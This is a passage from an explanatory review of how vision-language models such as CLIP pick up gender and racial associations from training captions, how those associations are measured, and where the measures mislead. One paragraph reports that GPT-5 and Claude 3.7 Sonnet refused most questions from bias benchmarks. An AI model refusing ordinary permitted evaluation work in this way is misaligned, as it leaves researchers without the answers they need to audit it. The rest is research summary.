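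These numbers are small compared with the cosines. The filter for LAION-400M, for example, dropped any pair with a cosine below 0.3. But the softmax divides by the temperature again before it computes probabilities, so a cosine difference of 0.014 multiplies the odds of a label by 3.9. If "criminal" and a neutral label were tied at 50% each for one face, a second face with a cosine 0.014 higher for "criminal" and the same cosine for the neutral label would get 80% for "criminal".

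Ranking images doesn't require the softmax, because only the order of the cosines matters. When all the images are plain photographs of faces and the caption fits none of them in particular, their cosines may lie close together. Suppose the cosines within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.014, the same size as the gap between the groups. If 1% of the lower-scoring group is above a cut-off, about 9% of the higher-scoring group will be above it. With a standard deviation of 0.05, only about 2% would be. The effect of an association on a ranking depends on how much else varies between the images, and it grows towards the top of the list, which is the part people look at. The spread in this example is invented, but the assumed gap of one standard deviation is close to the 1.05 that Hamidieh and colleagues measured for "terrorist".

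*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows this kind of reordering in real models. The method automatically describes every image in a collection, retrieves the images that best match a query, and compares how often each feature appears in those images and in the whole collection. When the researchers searched the FairFace photographs for "good" with AIMv2, another model that scores images against text, smiling faces were over-represented among the top results. They also searched for "person", which describes every photograph equally well and so gives the model no proper basis for ranking one face above another. Slight differences in score therefore decided the order, and the share of images described as showing an Asian woman was 19 percentage points higher among AIMv2's top results than in the full set.

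### Where the ideal fails

The derivation assumes that each combination of a whole image and a whole caption has a frequency. In practice, nearly every photograph appears once or a few times, with one caption, so a model that fitted the data exactly would memorise the pairs and learn nothing about groups. Associations form because the encoder cannot do this and has to give similar images similar embeddings. The model therefore scores captions for a new face based on the captions of the faces it resembles.

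That limited capacity also introduces errors. Uesaka and colleagues say a real encoder will miss the ideal score because training may stop at a suboptimal solution and because a cosine between two points cannot express every pattern of PMI. Their example is the caption "a photo of dogs", which fits a wide variety of pictures, including all those that fit "a photo of poodles". A single point in the embedding space represents this breadth poorly.

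An unwanted association that is really in the data is part of the ideal score, so a larger model that fits the data better would preserve it and could keep making such errors. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models on pictures of cars with misleading surroundings, such as a pickup truck on a city street beside a traffic light. The number of parameters had almost no relation to accuracy on the hardest combinations (a rank correlation of 0.05), although it clearly predicted accuracy on ordinary images (0.68). The amount of training data was a better predictor. Among models trained on about two billion pairs, those trained on a carefully filtered dataset beat those trained on an unfiltered one by 25 percentage points. The test involved cars, not people, but the errors came from things that usually appear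 together.

Another problem is that the audit counted words, while the model learns from whole captions. In a caption such as "Iraqi police arrest two men", the word "Iraqi" already predicts Middle Eastern faces, so the model can match the caption to the picture well without linking "arrest" to those faces. The ratio of 3.06 also pools 63 words, so the ratio for "criminal" alone could be higher or lower.

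Averages can also mislead, because a group's ratio is the average of the ratios for its individual images, while a test of the model usually averages the scores, which are logarithms. Suppose that 10% of a group's pictures show armed men and have a ratio of 21.6, while the other 90% are unremarkable and have a ratio of 1. The average ratio is 3.06, as in the audit, and its logarithm is 1.12. But the average of the logarithms is only 0.31, and an ideal encoder would give an ordinary portrait from this group no extra score. Armed men in news pictures therefore cannot by themselves explain the link that Hamidieh and colleagues found in plain photographs of faces. Either crime words also accompany ordinary portraits of Middle Eastern people, or the encoder does not fully separate the face from the scenes in which it usually appears.

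### Indirect routes

Training can also link a group to a word that never describes anyone in that group. The simplest way is through captions that describe a scene. The contrastive loss compares one embedding of the whole image with one embedding of the whole text, and does not record which word belongs to which person. If a caption says that a detective has arrested a burglar, and the image shows both men, the training step moves the image's embedding towards both words. Girrbach and colleagues found both men and women in 17% of the LAION-400M images that show people, and note that the alt text describes the entire image, not particular individuals.

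*When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) shows the resulting confusion with objects. When CLIP receives a picture of a lemon and an aubergine and has to choose the lemon's colour, it tends to choose purple. The error remained when the objects were side by side, one above the other, on a diagonal or of different sizes. An encoder that mixes up the colours of two objects could just as easily apply "burglar" to the detective.

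Girrbach and colleagues point out that when two words often occur together and one of them also appears with a particular group, the other can become associated with that group too. For example, "gang" and "prison" might occur together in captions of buildings and book covers, with nobody in the picture. The text encoder would learn to place the two words near each other. If "prison" then appears mostly with pictures of men, "gang" will also become associated with men, even though counting words in the captions of those pictures might show no such link.

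*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) provides evidence that relationships between words affect what an encoder recognises in a picture. Qu and Xie calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of word pairs in LAION-400M's captions, which measures how much more often two words occur together than expected by chance. They then generated 200,000 images, each showing a familiar object with something else. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M identified the object 14 percentage points more often when the PMI of its name and the other word was in the top 5% than when it was among the lowest. Pasting a small picture of an unlikely companion onto a real photograph reduced accuracy by up to 10 points, although the main object was still there. LLaVA, a multimodal language model built on CLIP, showed the same pattern. It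 also tended to answer "yes" when a question named two things that often occur together, whatever the picture showed. Qu and Xie studied objects, so their results make it plausible that social associations spread in the same way but do not demonstrate it.

The third route is through proxies. For example, machine-like cockpits can keep pilots linked with men. A language model suggested the possible proxies for gender that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used, which also include computers and briefcases.

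A proxy can create an association even when its effect on the embeddings is small. A cosine is a sum of contributions from different directions in the embedding space. Suppose that one direction stands for machinery, that the embedding of "pilot" has a component of 0.2 along it, and that pictures of men have a component 0.05 larger than pictures of women. Machinery then raises the cosine between "pilot" and a picture of a man by 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 relative to a picture of a woman. At a temperature of 0.01, this adds 1 to the score and multiplies the odds of matching "pilot" to the man rather than the woman by 2.7. This can happen even if neither picture shows a machine, because training has already moved images of men in that direction. A model can therefore associate pilots with men even when the pilots in its training data are balanced by gender, and later experiments try to remove the proxies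 as well.

### Reproducing a frequency and amplifying it

A model reproduces an association when its outputs differ between groups by as much as the training data do, and amplifies it when they differ by more. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) traces the term "bias amplification" to work by Zhao and colleagues on recognising situations in pictures. A later version by Wang and Russakovsky takes account of how common each group is. For *G* groups and *K* labels, it is

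$$\frac{1}{GK}\sum_{g,k}\bigl[y_{gk}\,\Delta_{gk}-(1-y_{gk})\,\Delta_{gk}\bigr],\qquad \Delta_{gk}=P(\hat{k}\mid g)-P(k\mid g)$$

Here Δ is the rate at which the model predicts label *k* for group *g*, minus the rate in the data. The value of *y* is 1 if the label occurs with the group more often than chance would predict, and 0 if not. A model that predicted "pilot" for 6% of men and 1% of women, the same rates as in the first pilot dataset, would score zero. It would have reproduced the association in the data without strengthening it, so a score of zero doesn't mean that a model is unbiased. A model that predicted "pilot" for 9% of men and 0.5% of women would score 1.75 percentage points, and one that predicted it for 4% and 3% would score below zero because it weakened the association. *From Global to Local* (2025) applies a measure of this kind to question-answering models built on CLIP.

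In principle, training should reproduce frequencies, since both losses are lowest when the model's probabilities match those in the data. Amplification can begin when the model turns those probabilities into an answer. Suppose captions call 60% of women in white coats nurses and 40% doctors, and the reverse for men. A captioner that learned these figures perfectly and chose words at random in those proportions would reproduce the 20-point gap between women and men. If it always chose the likelier word, it would call every woman a nurse and every man a doctor.

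Zero-shot classification can amplify for a different reason, because PMI does not account for how common a label is. Suppose "teacher" appears in 20 times as many captions as "criminal" and equally often with both groups, while "criminal" follows the ratios from the audit. The table shows the probability each kind of ideal model would assign to "criminal" if those were the only two labels.

| Perceived group | Contrastive encoder | Captioning model |
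|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | 75% | 13% |
| White | 44% | 4% |

The odds differ between the groups by a factor of 3.9 in both columns, so in that sense both models reproduce the data. But the gap in percentage points is more than 30 for the encoder and less than 10 for the captioner. The captioner's tendency to produce common words, which *MASS* treats as a flaw to correct, makes it less likely here to apply a rare and damaging label to people.

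Imperfect training can amplify associations too. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) created artificial groups by inverting the colours of some images in standard small-image datasets, which let them control how closely the groups matched the labels. Their classifiers consistently amplified the association when groups and labels were partly related, but not when they were unrelated. Very small models amplified it the most, probably because they relied on whatever was easiest to detect. Amplification fell as models grew, then rose again in the largest. Hall and colleagues attribute this rise to the largest models using group membership to make more confident predictions. Amplification was lower when the training set was very small or very large.

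The most relevant finding for photographs of people is that the models amplified an association mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the label. When the label was easier, they dampened the association early in training. These were ordinary classifiers with two labels, so the results may not carry over to contrastive encoders. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained CLIP models for longer on unaltered data, the association between gender and occupation grew. They think this was probably because the models had more time to absorb what was in the data, which would be reproduction rather than amplification.

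In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) derive how model size and training time affect "amplification" in simple linear models. They use the word to mean a widening gap in error rates between groups, not a stronger association, so their theory is less useful here than the shared term suggests.

If the finding by Hall and colleagues applies to web images, training should affect gender and racial associations differently. A person's apparent gender is usually easier to see in a photograph than their occupation, so models should tend to amplify links between the two. Perceived race is harder to judge, and the two people who checked the LAION-400M labels often disagreed about it. If an encoder can't reliably distinguish racial groups either, it will blend the captions of several groups, and its racial associations may be weaker than those in its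 data.

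## How is an association in a model measured, and when does the measure mislead?

To compare a model's associations with those in its training data, researchers need to measure both. They measure the data's associations by counting captions. For the model, they mostly use one of three measures: an association test on its embeddings, a correlation between its scores and human ratings, or a forced choice between two pictures. The results of all three depend heavily on the photographs and words used.

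### The association test

The embedding association test extends the method that Caliskan and colleagues applied to word vectors. It needs two groups, *X* and *Y* (such as pictures of young and old people), and two sets of attributes, *A* and *B* (such as pleasant and unpleasant words). For each item *w* in either group, the test takes the average cosine with *A* and subtracts the average cosine with *B*:

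$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size *d* is the gap between the two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation across all the items:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

A positive *d* means that *X* is closer to *A* than *Y* is. If the groups are the same size, *d* cannot exceed 2.

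Many words have no natural opposite to serve as *B*. "Nurse" is one, and "terrorist" is another. Girrbach and colleagues therefore used a single-category form, which compares the groups on one word *c*:

$$d(c)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}\cos(x,c)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}\cos(y,c)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\cos(w,c)}$$

Suppose a model gives these invented cosines for four photographs:

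| Photograph | "a photo of a nurse" | "a photo of a person" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Woman 2 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Man 1 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Man 2 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

For "nurse", the women average 0.25 and the men 0.22, a gap of 0.03. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.021, so *d* is about 1.4, which is a large effect. But the women are also 0.03 closer to "person", a caption that fits everyone. Subtracting the second column from the first leaves both groups with an average of 0.015 and a *d* of zero, so the gap between these women and men is not specific to the word "nurse".

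Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, found that CLIP matched "a photo of a person" most closely with Asian women and least closely with Black men. They subtracted the cosine for a neutral caption before comparing groups on any trait. The two-category test makes a similar correction, because a group's general closeness to text raises its cosines with *A* and *B* alike. A search tool that ranks pictures by raw cosines doesn't correct for this, so its users would still see pictures of Asian women first.

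An effect size also depends on how much the photographs vary. If the cosines in the example were twice as spread out around the same averages, *d* would fall by half. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, the gap of 0.03 would still multiply the odds of the label "nurse", relative to a label that fits both groups equally, by about 20. Varied photographs can therefore make an association look weak. For example, Hausladen and colleagues could clearly separate groups of synthetic faces with the same expression, lighting and pose, but the groups overlapped in two collections of ordinary photographs.

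### Human ratings and forced choices

The second measure tests whether a model ranks faces as people do. Researchers collect human ratings of a trait, such as trustworthiness, for a set of faces and correlate them with the model's scores for the same faces. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) compared 43 CLIP models with human impressions this way.

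A high correlation means that two sets of scores rise and fall together, but the scores themselves may be far apart. If people rate three faces 2, 3 and 4, and a model rates them 5, 5.5 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues, 2026), a study from a company that sells beauty advice, compared ratings of 102 faces by Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok with those of 2,513 people. The models ranked the faces much as people did, but gave higher ratings and used a narrower range. Similar rankings can also have different causes. A face's age predicted both the human and the model ratings, but the effects of gender and ethnicity were inconsistent across models.

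The human ratings also limit how strong the correlation can be. According to research that Grandas and colleagues review, about 60% of the variation in attractiveness ratings reflects shared taste, and the rest is individual. A model that captured the shared taste perfectly would correlate at about 0.77 (the square root of 0.6) with one typical person's ratings, but at nearly 1 with the average ratings of thousands of people. A weak correlation may therefore mean only that there were too few raters, or that people disagree about the trait. The choice of faces also affects how well a model scores. Grandas and colleagues point out that a 2025 test of ChatGPT relied partly on pairs from opposite ends of each trait, which are the easiest to tell apart.

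The third measure, forced choice, suits multimodal language models because developers often give outsiders access only to the models' answers. The researcher shows the model two pictures and asks, for example, which person earns more. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the model picks a given group. Ideally, the pictures are edited versions of one photograph that differ in little besides the person's apparent race or gender. A win rate measures the consistency of a preference rather than its strength, so a model with only a slight preference may still pick the same group every time.

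### How the choice of words and pictures changes the result

The direction of a measured association can change depending on whether the test uses images or text. In 2025, Ghate and colleagues tested 131 CLIP models, using either images or text for the groups and either images or text for pleasant and unpleasant things, which gave four combinations. Older people were closer to the pleasant side when both were images, but younger people were closer when both were text. The average *d* for age across all the combinations was 0.007, with a standard deviation of 0.743, so anyone who saw only the average would conclude that the models had no association with age.

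Ghate and colleagues suggest that the older-sounding names in the text tests may be too rare for the models to represent well, and that pictures convey more about age than names do. Their tests don't directly support either idea. The race association also changed direction in one combination. When they compared photographs of faces with pleasant and unpleasant words, African American faces were on average closer to the pleasant words, whereas the other three combinations favoured European Americans. Comparing photographs with words is the closest of the four combinations to how people use CLIP.

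They then tried to make the tests more consistent by replacing the pleasant and unpleasant items from earlier studies. The new items were the 25 most pleasant and 25 most unpleasant of 900 pictures rated by 822 people, along with 25 words of each kind from a rated dictionary. The variance of the effect sizes fell from 0.62 to 0.59 overall, but by 34% in the text-only tests. The share of results with a *d* of at least 0.2 in the human direction rose from 68% to 70%. The new items therefore removed some noise, but most of the variation remained, and some of it presumably reflects real differences between the models.

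Even carefully rated items can introduce an unintended association. Two of the 25 unpleasant pictures show Ku Klux Klan rallies. People rated them as unpleasant, but their subject is race, so they are a poor choice for testing whether a model links race with unpleasantness.

### Objects and backgrounds that give gender away

Tests with everyday photographs have a further problem, because men and women tend to appear in different surroundings. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) examined four widely used collections: COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE. The researchers trained classifiers to guess a person's gender without a clear view of the person. With equal numbers of men and women, random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Classifiers given only a list of the objects in the picture were right 71% to 81% of the time, depending on the collection.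 The background alone, with the person blacked out, gave 58% to 66% accuracy, and a blurry grid of 8 by 8 coloured squares gave 56% to 68%. Lighting was almost useless except in PHASE, where it gave 60%.

They then altered these features and measured the models' gender bias again. They blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects, blurred the background, shifted the colours or changed the brightness. People shown samples of the altered pictures still gave the original gender at least 99.5% of the time.

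For multimodal language models, the score was the difference between how often a model answered "yes" for men and for women, over 81 questions about personality, skills and jobs. For contrastive encoders, it was based on the share of men and women among the 1,000 best matches for captions such as "a photo of a doctor":

$$\text{MaxSkew@}1000=\max_{g}\,\log\frac{\phi_g}{1/2}$$

Here *φ* is the share of the results that show gender *g*. The score is zero when men and women appear equally often.

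Blacking out 10% of the objects in the pictures changed the score of LLaVA-OneVision, a multimodal language model, by about 20% on average, and the score of one CLIP model by 17%. The lightest background blur changed LLaVA-OneVision's score on COCO-gender by 166%. Changing the brightness usually made little difference, which suggests that the other changes didn't shift the scores only by making the pictures look odd. Altering features that revealed more about gender tended to shift the scores more, with a correlation of 0.54 for the contrastive encoders and 0.31 for the multimodal language models.

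The largest percentage changes exaggerate the problem because they start from tiny scores. LLaVA-OneVision originally answered "yes" 1.1 percentage points more often for women, and after the blur the gap was 3.0 points. On FACET, blacking out objects moved Qwen2-VL from the least biased model in the ranking to the second most biased, although its score changed by only about half a percentage point. With differences this small, the rankings mean little even for unaltered pictures.

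The blur also increased the measured bias in that example, so the original backgrounds had not been creating it. A background can hide an association as well as produce a false one, and researchers cannot tell which has happened from a score on ordinary photographs alone. Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a collection free of these features, and they recommend reporting each bias score with how much it changes when the pictures are altered.

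### Changing only the face

In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the surroundings fixed. They chose eight real photographs for each of six occupations: CEO, doctor, cook, nurse, teacher and lawyer. An image-editing model then produced ten versions of each photograph, one for each combination of five races and two genders, changing as little as possible besides the face. In a check, 97.9% of the 480 pictures conveyed the intended race and gender.

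In the forced-choice part of the benchmark, a model gets two versions of the same photograph and has to pick who earns more, who is better educated, or whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching. Each of the 48 photographs has ten versions, which make 45 pairs, so there are 2,160 comparisons per question. Chen and colleagues tested every pair twice, with the order reversed, and kept the result only if the model picked the same picture both times. This removed 19.2% of comparisons, mostly because the models refused to answer.

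The models still showed strong preferences when the clothes and room were the same in each pair, so these cannot easily explain the choices. On income, the average win rate between two groups was 38 to 43 percentage points from an even split in the four models with reported results (versions of Gemini, GPT, Llama and Qwen). The models tended to choose men over women, and often ranked Black women last. On whom to approach, they tended to choose women, and the average distance from an even split was 18 to 29 points. On education, the average distance ranged from 18 points for Llama to 42 for Gemini.

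Another part of the benchmark suggests how much the context in ordinary photographs can affect the measured association. Gemini chose a salary band for one person at a time, both in the benchmark's controlled pictures and in VisBias, an earlier collection of uncontrolled photographs. Chen and colleagues measured how far each group's answers departed from the overall pattern. The departure was about 12 times as large in the uncontrolled photographs as in the controlled pictures for Middle Eastern people, and 5 times as large for Black people. For education, it was smaller in the uncontrolled photographs for Black, Latino and Middle Eastern people. The collections also differ in other ways, so these ratios are only a rough guide to the effect of context.

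The edits can also alter a person's apparent age, expression or hair, and may put a woman's face on a man's body. Chen and colleagues report that their main findings held when they checked for several such flaws, but the 48 source photographs cover only a small part of working life.

### Errors that imitate data transmission

Suppose that 60% of the women in a test collection are in kitchens, compared with 20% of the men, and that a kitchen raises the cosine with "cook" by 0.03. The women will then average 0.012 closer to "cook", even if the model ignores gender. If the cosines otherwise have a standard deviation of 0.02, *d* is about 0.5. Such a model has learned only that cooks work in kitchens, but if the training captions also mention cooking more often with women, it will seem to have learned the link between women and cooking from them. The link between cooks and kitchens may come from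 the captions too, but it is a different association. Uniforms and other clothing can have the same effect.

Clothing can also distort counts of gender in the training data. Girrbach and colleagues found that their gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when most of the person was hidden. If a classifier labels nearly everyone in a nurse's uniform a woman, it will overstate how often "nurse" appears with women. A test that uses similar labels for its photographs may also overstate the model's association, and the two errors will look like agreement between the data and the model.

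The measure can also mislead when the test photographs come from the model's training set. The model may match a picture with "nurse" because it learned that picture's caption, and even new pictures from the same source share that source's typical settings. Girrbach and colleagues compared gender associations in LAION-400M with those of a CLIP model trained on it. The correlation was 0.84 when they tested the model with photographs from LAION-400M, and 0.75 and 0.80 with two other collections. The choice of photographs therefore affects the result, but memorised pictures cannot explain most of the agreement, because one of the other collections consists of synthetic faces.

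### Errors that hide it

Random mistakes in labels shrink the measured gap between groups. If 10% of the people in each of two equal groups belong in the other, the measured gap is 80% of the true one. At 25%, it is half. Race labels are less reliable than gender labels, and this alone could make the match between data and model look weaker for race than for gender.

Averaging can also hide associations. A model that links nursing with women and engineering with men may score near zero if a test adds up signed differences across occupations.

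Multimodal language models can refuse so many questions that too few answers remain to measure an association. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 refused 49% to 97% of the questions they sampled from four bias benchmarks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81% to 100%. The remaining answers may also be unrepresentative if a model refuses more often for some groups than for others. In the face-only benchmark, the share of usable comparisons varied only modestly by race overall, but varied more for the question about whom the user would feel comfortable approaching.

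## How closely do a model's associations follow its training data?

If captions are the source of a model's associations, the model should associate women more strongly with words that appear in captions of pictures of women. Researchers have tested this by comparing many words within one model and by comparing models trained on different data. Neither method deliberately changes the data to measure the effect, so both produce only correlations.

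### From a stereotype back to its captions

The simplest test is to find a stereotype in a model and then look for it in captions. In 2024, Hamidieh and colleagues searched the FairFace photographs with a model from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains and publishes versions of CLIP. More than half of the 100 best matches for "a photo of a homemaker" were Indian women. The researchers then chose seven occupations that the model linked with one gender and counted the male and female pronouns in LAION-400M captions that mentioned each occupation.

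| Word | Share with female pronouns | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Maid | 72.1% | 6,917 |
| Nurse | 69.0% | 18,742 |
| Housekeeper | 65.7% | 787 |
| Assistant | 43.6% | 12,423 |
| Farmer | 32.6% | 11,493 |
| Porter | 32.1% | 2,784 |
| CEO | 25.8% | 11,939 |

The order fits familiar stereotypes, but Hamidieh and colleagues offer this only as a proof of concept. They chose the words because the model stereotyped them, so the table can't show whether words without a stereotype have more balanced captions. A pronoun may also refer to someone else, such as the nurse's patient. The percentages need a baseline, because the figure for "porter" would be ordinary if two thirds of all pronouns in captions were male. Pronouns also cannot explain why "homemaker" returned Indian women in particular.

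### Two thousand social categories

In 2025, Girrbach and colleagues could test thousands of words, whether or not a model stereotyped them, because they had labelled the people in the pictures. Their main list came from earlier research on image search and included roles such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". They dropped words that appeared fewer than 100 times in LAION-400M, which left 2,261.

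For each word, the researchers found the captions that contained it, kept the pictures that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They compared this share with the model's single-category effect size *d*, which compares how close the word is to pictures of women and to pictures of men. The correlation between the two was 0.75 to 0.84, depending on the test photographs, and R-squared was 0.57 to 0.71. Eleven other CLIP models gave similar results. The match was weaker for a second word list, based on the one Hamidieh and colleagues used, probably because it contains more adjectives that often describe things other than people.

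Girrbach and colleagues then repeated the comparison with two early versions of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. They used prompts such as "A picture of a sailor", kept pictures showing one person of recognisable gender, and aimed for 100 per word. The share of women in these pictures correlated with the share in LAION-400M at 0.80 (R-squared about 0.64). Because this test uses counts of people rather than cosines, a quirk of the effect size cannot explain the result. However, both versions' training data came from parts of LAION-5B, and their text encoder came from CLIP. The captions in LAION-400M therefore predicted the behaviour of models with a somewhat different training history almost as well as they predicted CLIP's.

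Replacing the straight line with a curve raised R-squared by only one to three percentage points. The theory of contrastive training gives a likely reason. If women appear in a share *f* of a word's pictures and a share *F* of all the pictures, an ideal encoder that could see only gender would score the word higher for women than for men by

$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f}-\ln\frac{F}{1-F}$$

The formula's curve is almost straight when *f* is between 20% and 80%, so a straight line fits well unless many words appear almost entirely with one gender.

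The results for race were inconclusive because there were too few people who were not white, and small counts are unreliable. Suppose 2% of the people in a dataset belong to a group, and a word appears with 500 people. If the word and the group are unrelated, about 10 of those 500 people will belong to the group, and chance will typically move that number up or down by three. An error of nearly a third could hide a real association, so the results for race are not evidence that captions have no effect.

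### What R-squared means here

An R-squared of 0.71 means that a straight line accounts for 71% of the variation in *d* across words. It does not show that captions caused 71% of any one association, such as the link between nurses and women.

Suppose women appear in 20%, 50% and 80% of the pictures captioned with three invented words. One model gives the words effect sizes of −0.1, 0 and 0.1, a second gives −1, 0 and 1, and a third gives 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. R-squared is 1 for all three models, but the second model's associations are ten times as strong as the first's, and the third links every word with women, including the one that appears mostly with men. Even a perfect R-squared therefore doesn't rule out that something other than the captions strengthened all the associations or shifted them in one direction.

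The unexplained part is also hard to interpret. Girrbach and colleagues attribute it to indirect or nonlinear effects of the data and to amplification by the model, but measurement error must account for some of it. If a word has 100 usable pictures, the share showing women has a standard error of about five percentage points. If random error made up 10% of the variation in both measures, even a perfect relationship would produce an R-squared of 0.81. Indirect effects, such as an association with "gang" learned through "prison", also come from the training pairs. A model could therefore learn all its associations from the pairs even if the R-squared were well below 1.

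R-squared can also be high when the counted captions had little direct effect. Most nurses are women, and photographs of nurses, articles about them and employment statistics all reflect this, so any of these could predict a model's associations. A CLIP model trained from scratch learns only from its image-text pairs, so its associations cannot come from a separate language model or post-training. But it could still have learned to link women with nursing through a proxy, such as hospital uniforms.

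To find out how much of an association the captions caused, researchers would need to measure how far it falls when the captions change. If removing the link between nurses and women from the captions reduced *d* for "nurse" from 0.8 to 0.2, that link would have caused three quarters of the association. That share could be quite different for another word in the same model.

### A regression across 131 models

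Another approach is to compare models trained on different datasets. The 131 CLIP models that Ghate and colleagues tested in 2025 used 26 datasets and 55 architectures, and had between 102 million and 5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. With 26 tests per model, this gave 3,406 effect sizes. Their regression estimates how each feature of a model relates to the effect size while holding the others constant:

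$$d_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_1\log P_i+\beta_{\text{arch}(i)}+\beta_{\text{data}(i)}+\beta_4\log S_i+u_{0j}+u_{1j}\log P_i+u_{2j}\log S_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *P* is the number of parameters in model *i*, and *S* is the size of its training dataset. The terms marked *u* give each kind of test *j* its own baseline and let the effects of *P* and *S* differ between kinds of test. The last term is the remaining error.

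Ghate and colleagues first tried to estimate a separate effect for every dataset and architecture, but the calculation did not settle on an answer, so they grouped both into families. They compared each dataset family with Conceptual 12M, which they had expected to produce the weakest associations. Eight families had significantly higher effect sizes:

| Dataset family | Origin | Difference in *d* from Conceptual 12M |
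|---|---|---|
| DFN | Pairs that a purpose-trained neural network selected from CommonPool | 0.608 |
| CommonPool | Web pairs from Common Crawl | 0.399 |
| Merged-2B | LAION-2B combined with another web collection | 0.396 |
| WebLI | Google's multilingual web collection | 0.387 |
| DataComp | Pairs selected from CommonPool by simpler filters | 0.360 |
| WebImageText | OpenAI's unreleased collection | 0.351 |
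| LAION | Web pairs filtered with OpenAI's CLIP | 0.333 |
| MetaCLIP | Web pairs balanced to resemble OpenAI's collection | 0.314 |

Ghate and colleagues conclude that the choice of training dataset is the most important predictor of a model's associations, and that filtering the data for quality tends to strengthen them. Architecture, parameter count and dataset size had no significant effect.

Most of the dataset effect in the table comes from Conceptual 12M having low values and DFN having high ones. Apart from DFN, the listed families differ from one another by less than 0.1, while the standard deviation of all the effect sizes is about 0.77. The Conceptual 12M baseline may also depend on very few models. When Sarridis and colleagues listed every dataset with at least three models in the OpenCLIP collection, Conceptual 12M was not among them.

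Dataset families also differ in several ways at once. Conceptual 12M is far smaller than most of the others, and its creators filtered it by different rules. Ghate and colleagues suspect that removing people's names weakened its associations, but their regression cannot separate this effect from those of the other differences.

The evidence on filtering is also limited. DFN, DataComp and CommonPool all draw on the same image-caption pairs from the web. DFN's coefficient is more than 0.2 higher than the other two, but DataComp's is slightly lower than CommonPool's. Filtering with a neural network might strengthen associations even if filtering in general does not.

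The regression also combines social associations with harmless ones. By my count of the test categories, eight of the 26 tests measure whether flowers are closer to pleasant things than insects are, or whether musical instruments are closer than weapons.

Models with larger effects on these tests also tended to do better on 35 image classification and retrieval tasks, with average correlations of 0.56 for flowers and 0.78 for instruments. DFN's high coefficient could therefore partly reflect better models, which tend to associate flowers with pleasantness more strongly. For race and age, most correlations with performance were not significant, and for gender two were negative.

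DFN does well on a different measure. Sarridis and colleagues tested whether models could tell blond from non-blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and scored each model on the group for which it was least accurate, usually blond men. Models trained on the larger DFN dataset averaged 86.2%, the highest of any dataset, compared with 70.6% for WebImageText. The two findings are compatible because hair colour has a correct answer, unlike the pleasantness of a face. A better encoder may identify blond men more accurately and still place white faces closer to pleasant words.

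### CLIP and OpenCLIP

In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) made a narrower comparison between OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP. Both use the same loss and offer a smaller and a larger encoder trained on 400 million image-text pairs. The main known difference is the source of the pairs, which is WebImageText for CLIP and LAION-400M for OpenCLIP.

They measured how often each model gave people a crime-related label, then calculated the skew between two groups by dividing the difference in their rates by the lower rate. If a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminals, the skew is 0.5. For race, they averaged the skew over all pairs of groups. They used FairFace and PATA, a collection of images of people in everyday scenes.

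| Encoder and photographs | Gender, CLIP | Gender, OpenCLIP | Race, CLIP | Race, OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, FairFace | 1.19 | 0.45 | 1.81 | 1.64 |
| Smaller, PATA | 1.09 | 1.86 | 3.59 | 0.69 |
| Larger, FairFace | 0.23 | 2.18 | 5.28 | 2.76 |
| Larger, PATA | 0.20 | 3.10 | 1.54 | 2.18 |

With the larger encoder, gender skew is much higher for OpenCLIP in both photo collections. With the smaller encoder, the direction of the difference depends on the collection. Racial skew is lower for OpenCLIP in three of the four comparisons. The scores don't fully support either of the paper's conflicting summaries. According to the abstract, LAION data improve gender fairness, but according to the results section, OpenCLIP is consistently more gender-biased.

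Relative gaps can also exaggerate differences when a label is rare. The larger CLIP encoder gave a crime label to 13% of the FairFace photographs, and the larger OpenCLIP encoder gave one to 3%. If the photographs show equal numbers of men and women, CLIP's skew of 0.23 implies rates of about 14.3% for one gender and 11.7% for the other, and OpenCLIP's skew of 2.18 implies about 4.6% and 1.4%. The gap is roughly three percentage points in both models, although OpenCLIP's skew is more than nine times CLIP's.

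The comparison may also understate how much the data source matters, because LAION was modeled on WebImageText, as Hong and colleagues note, and was filtered with OpenAI's CLIP.

### Does more data strengthen associations?

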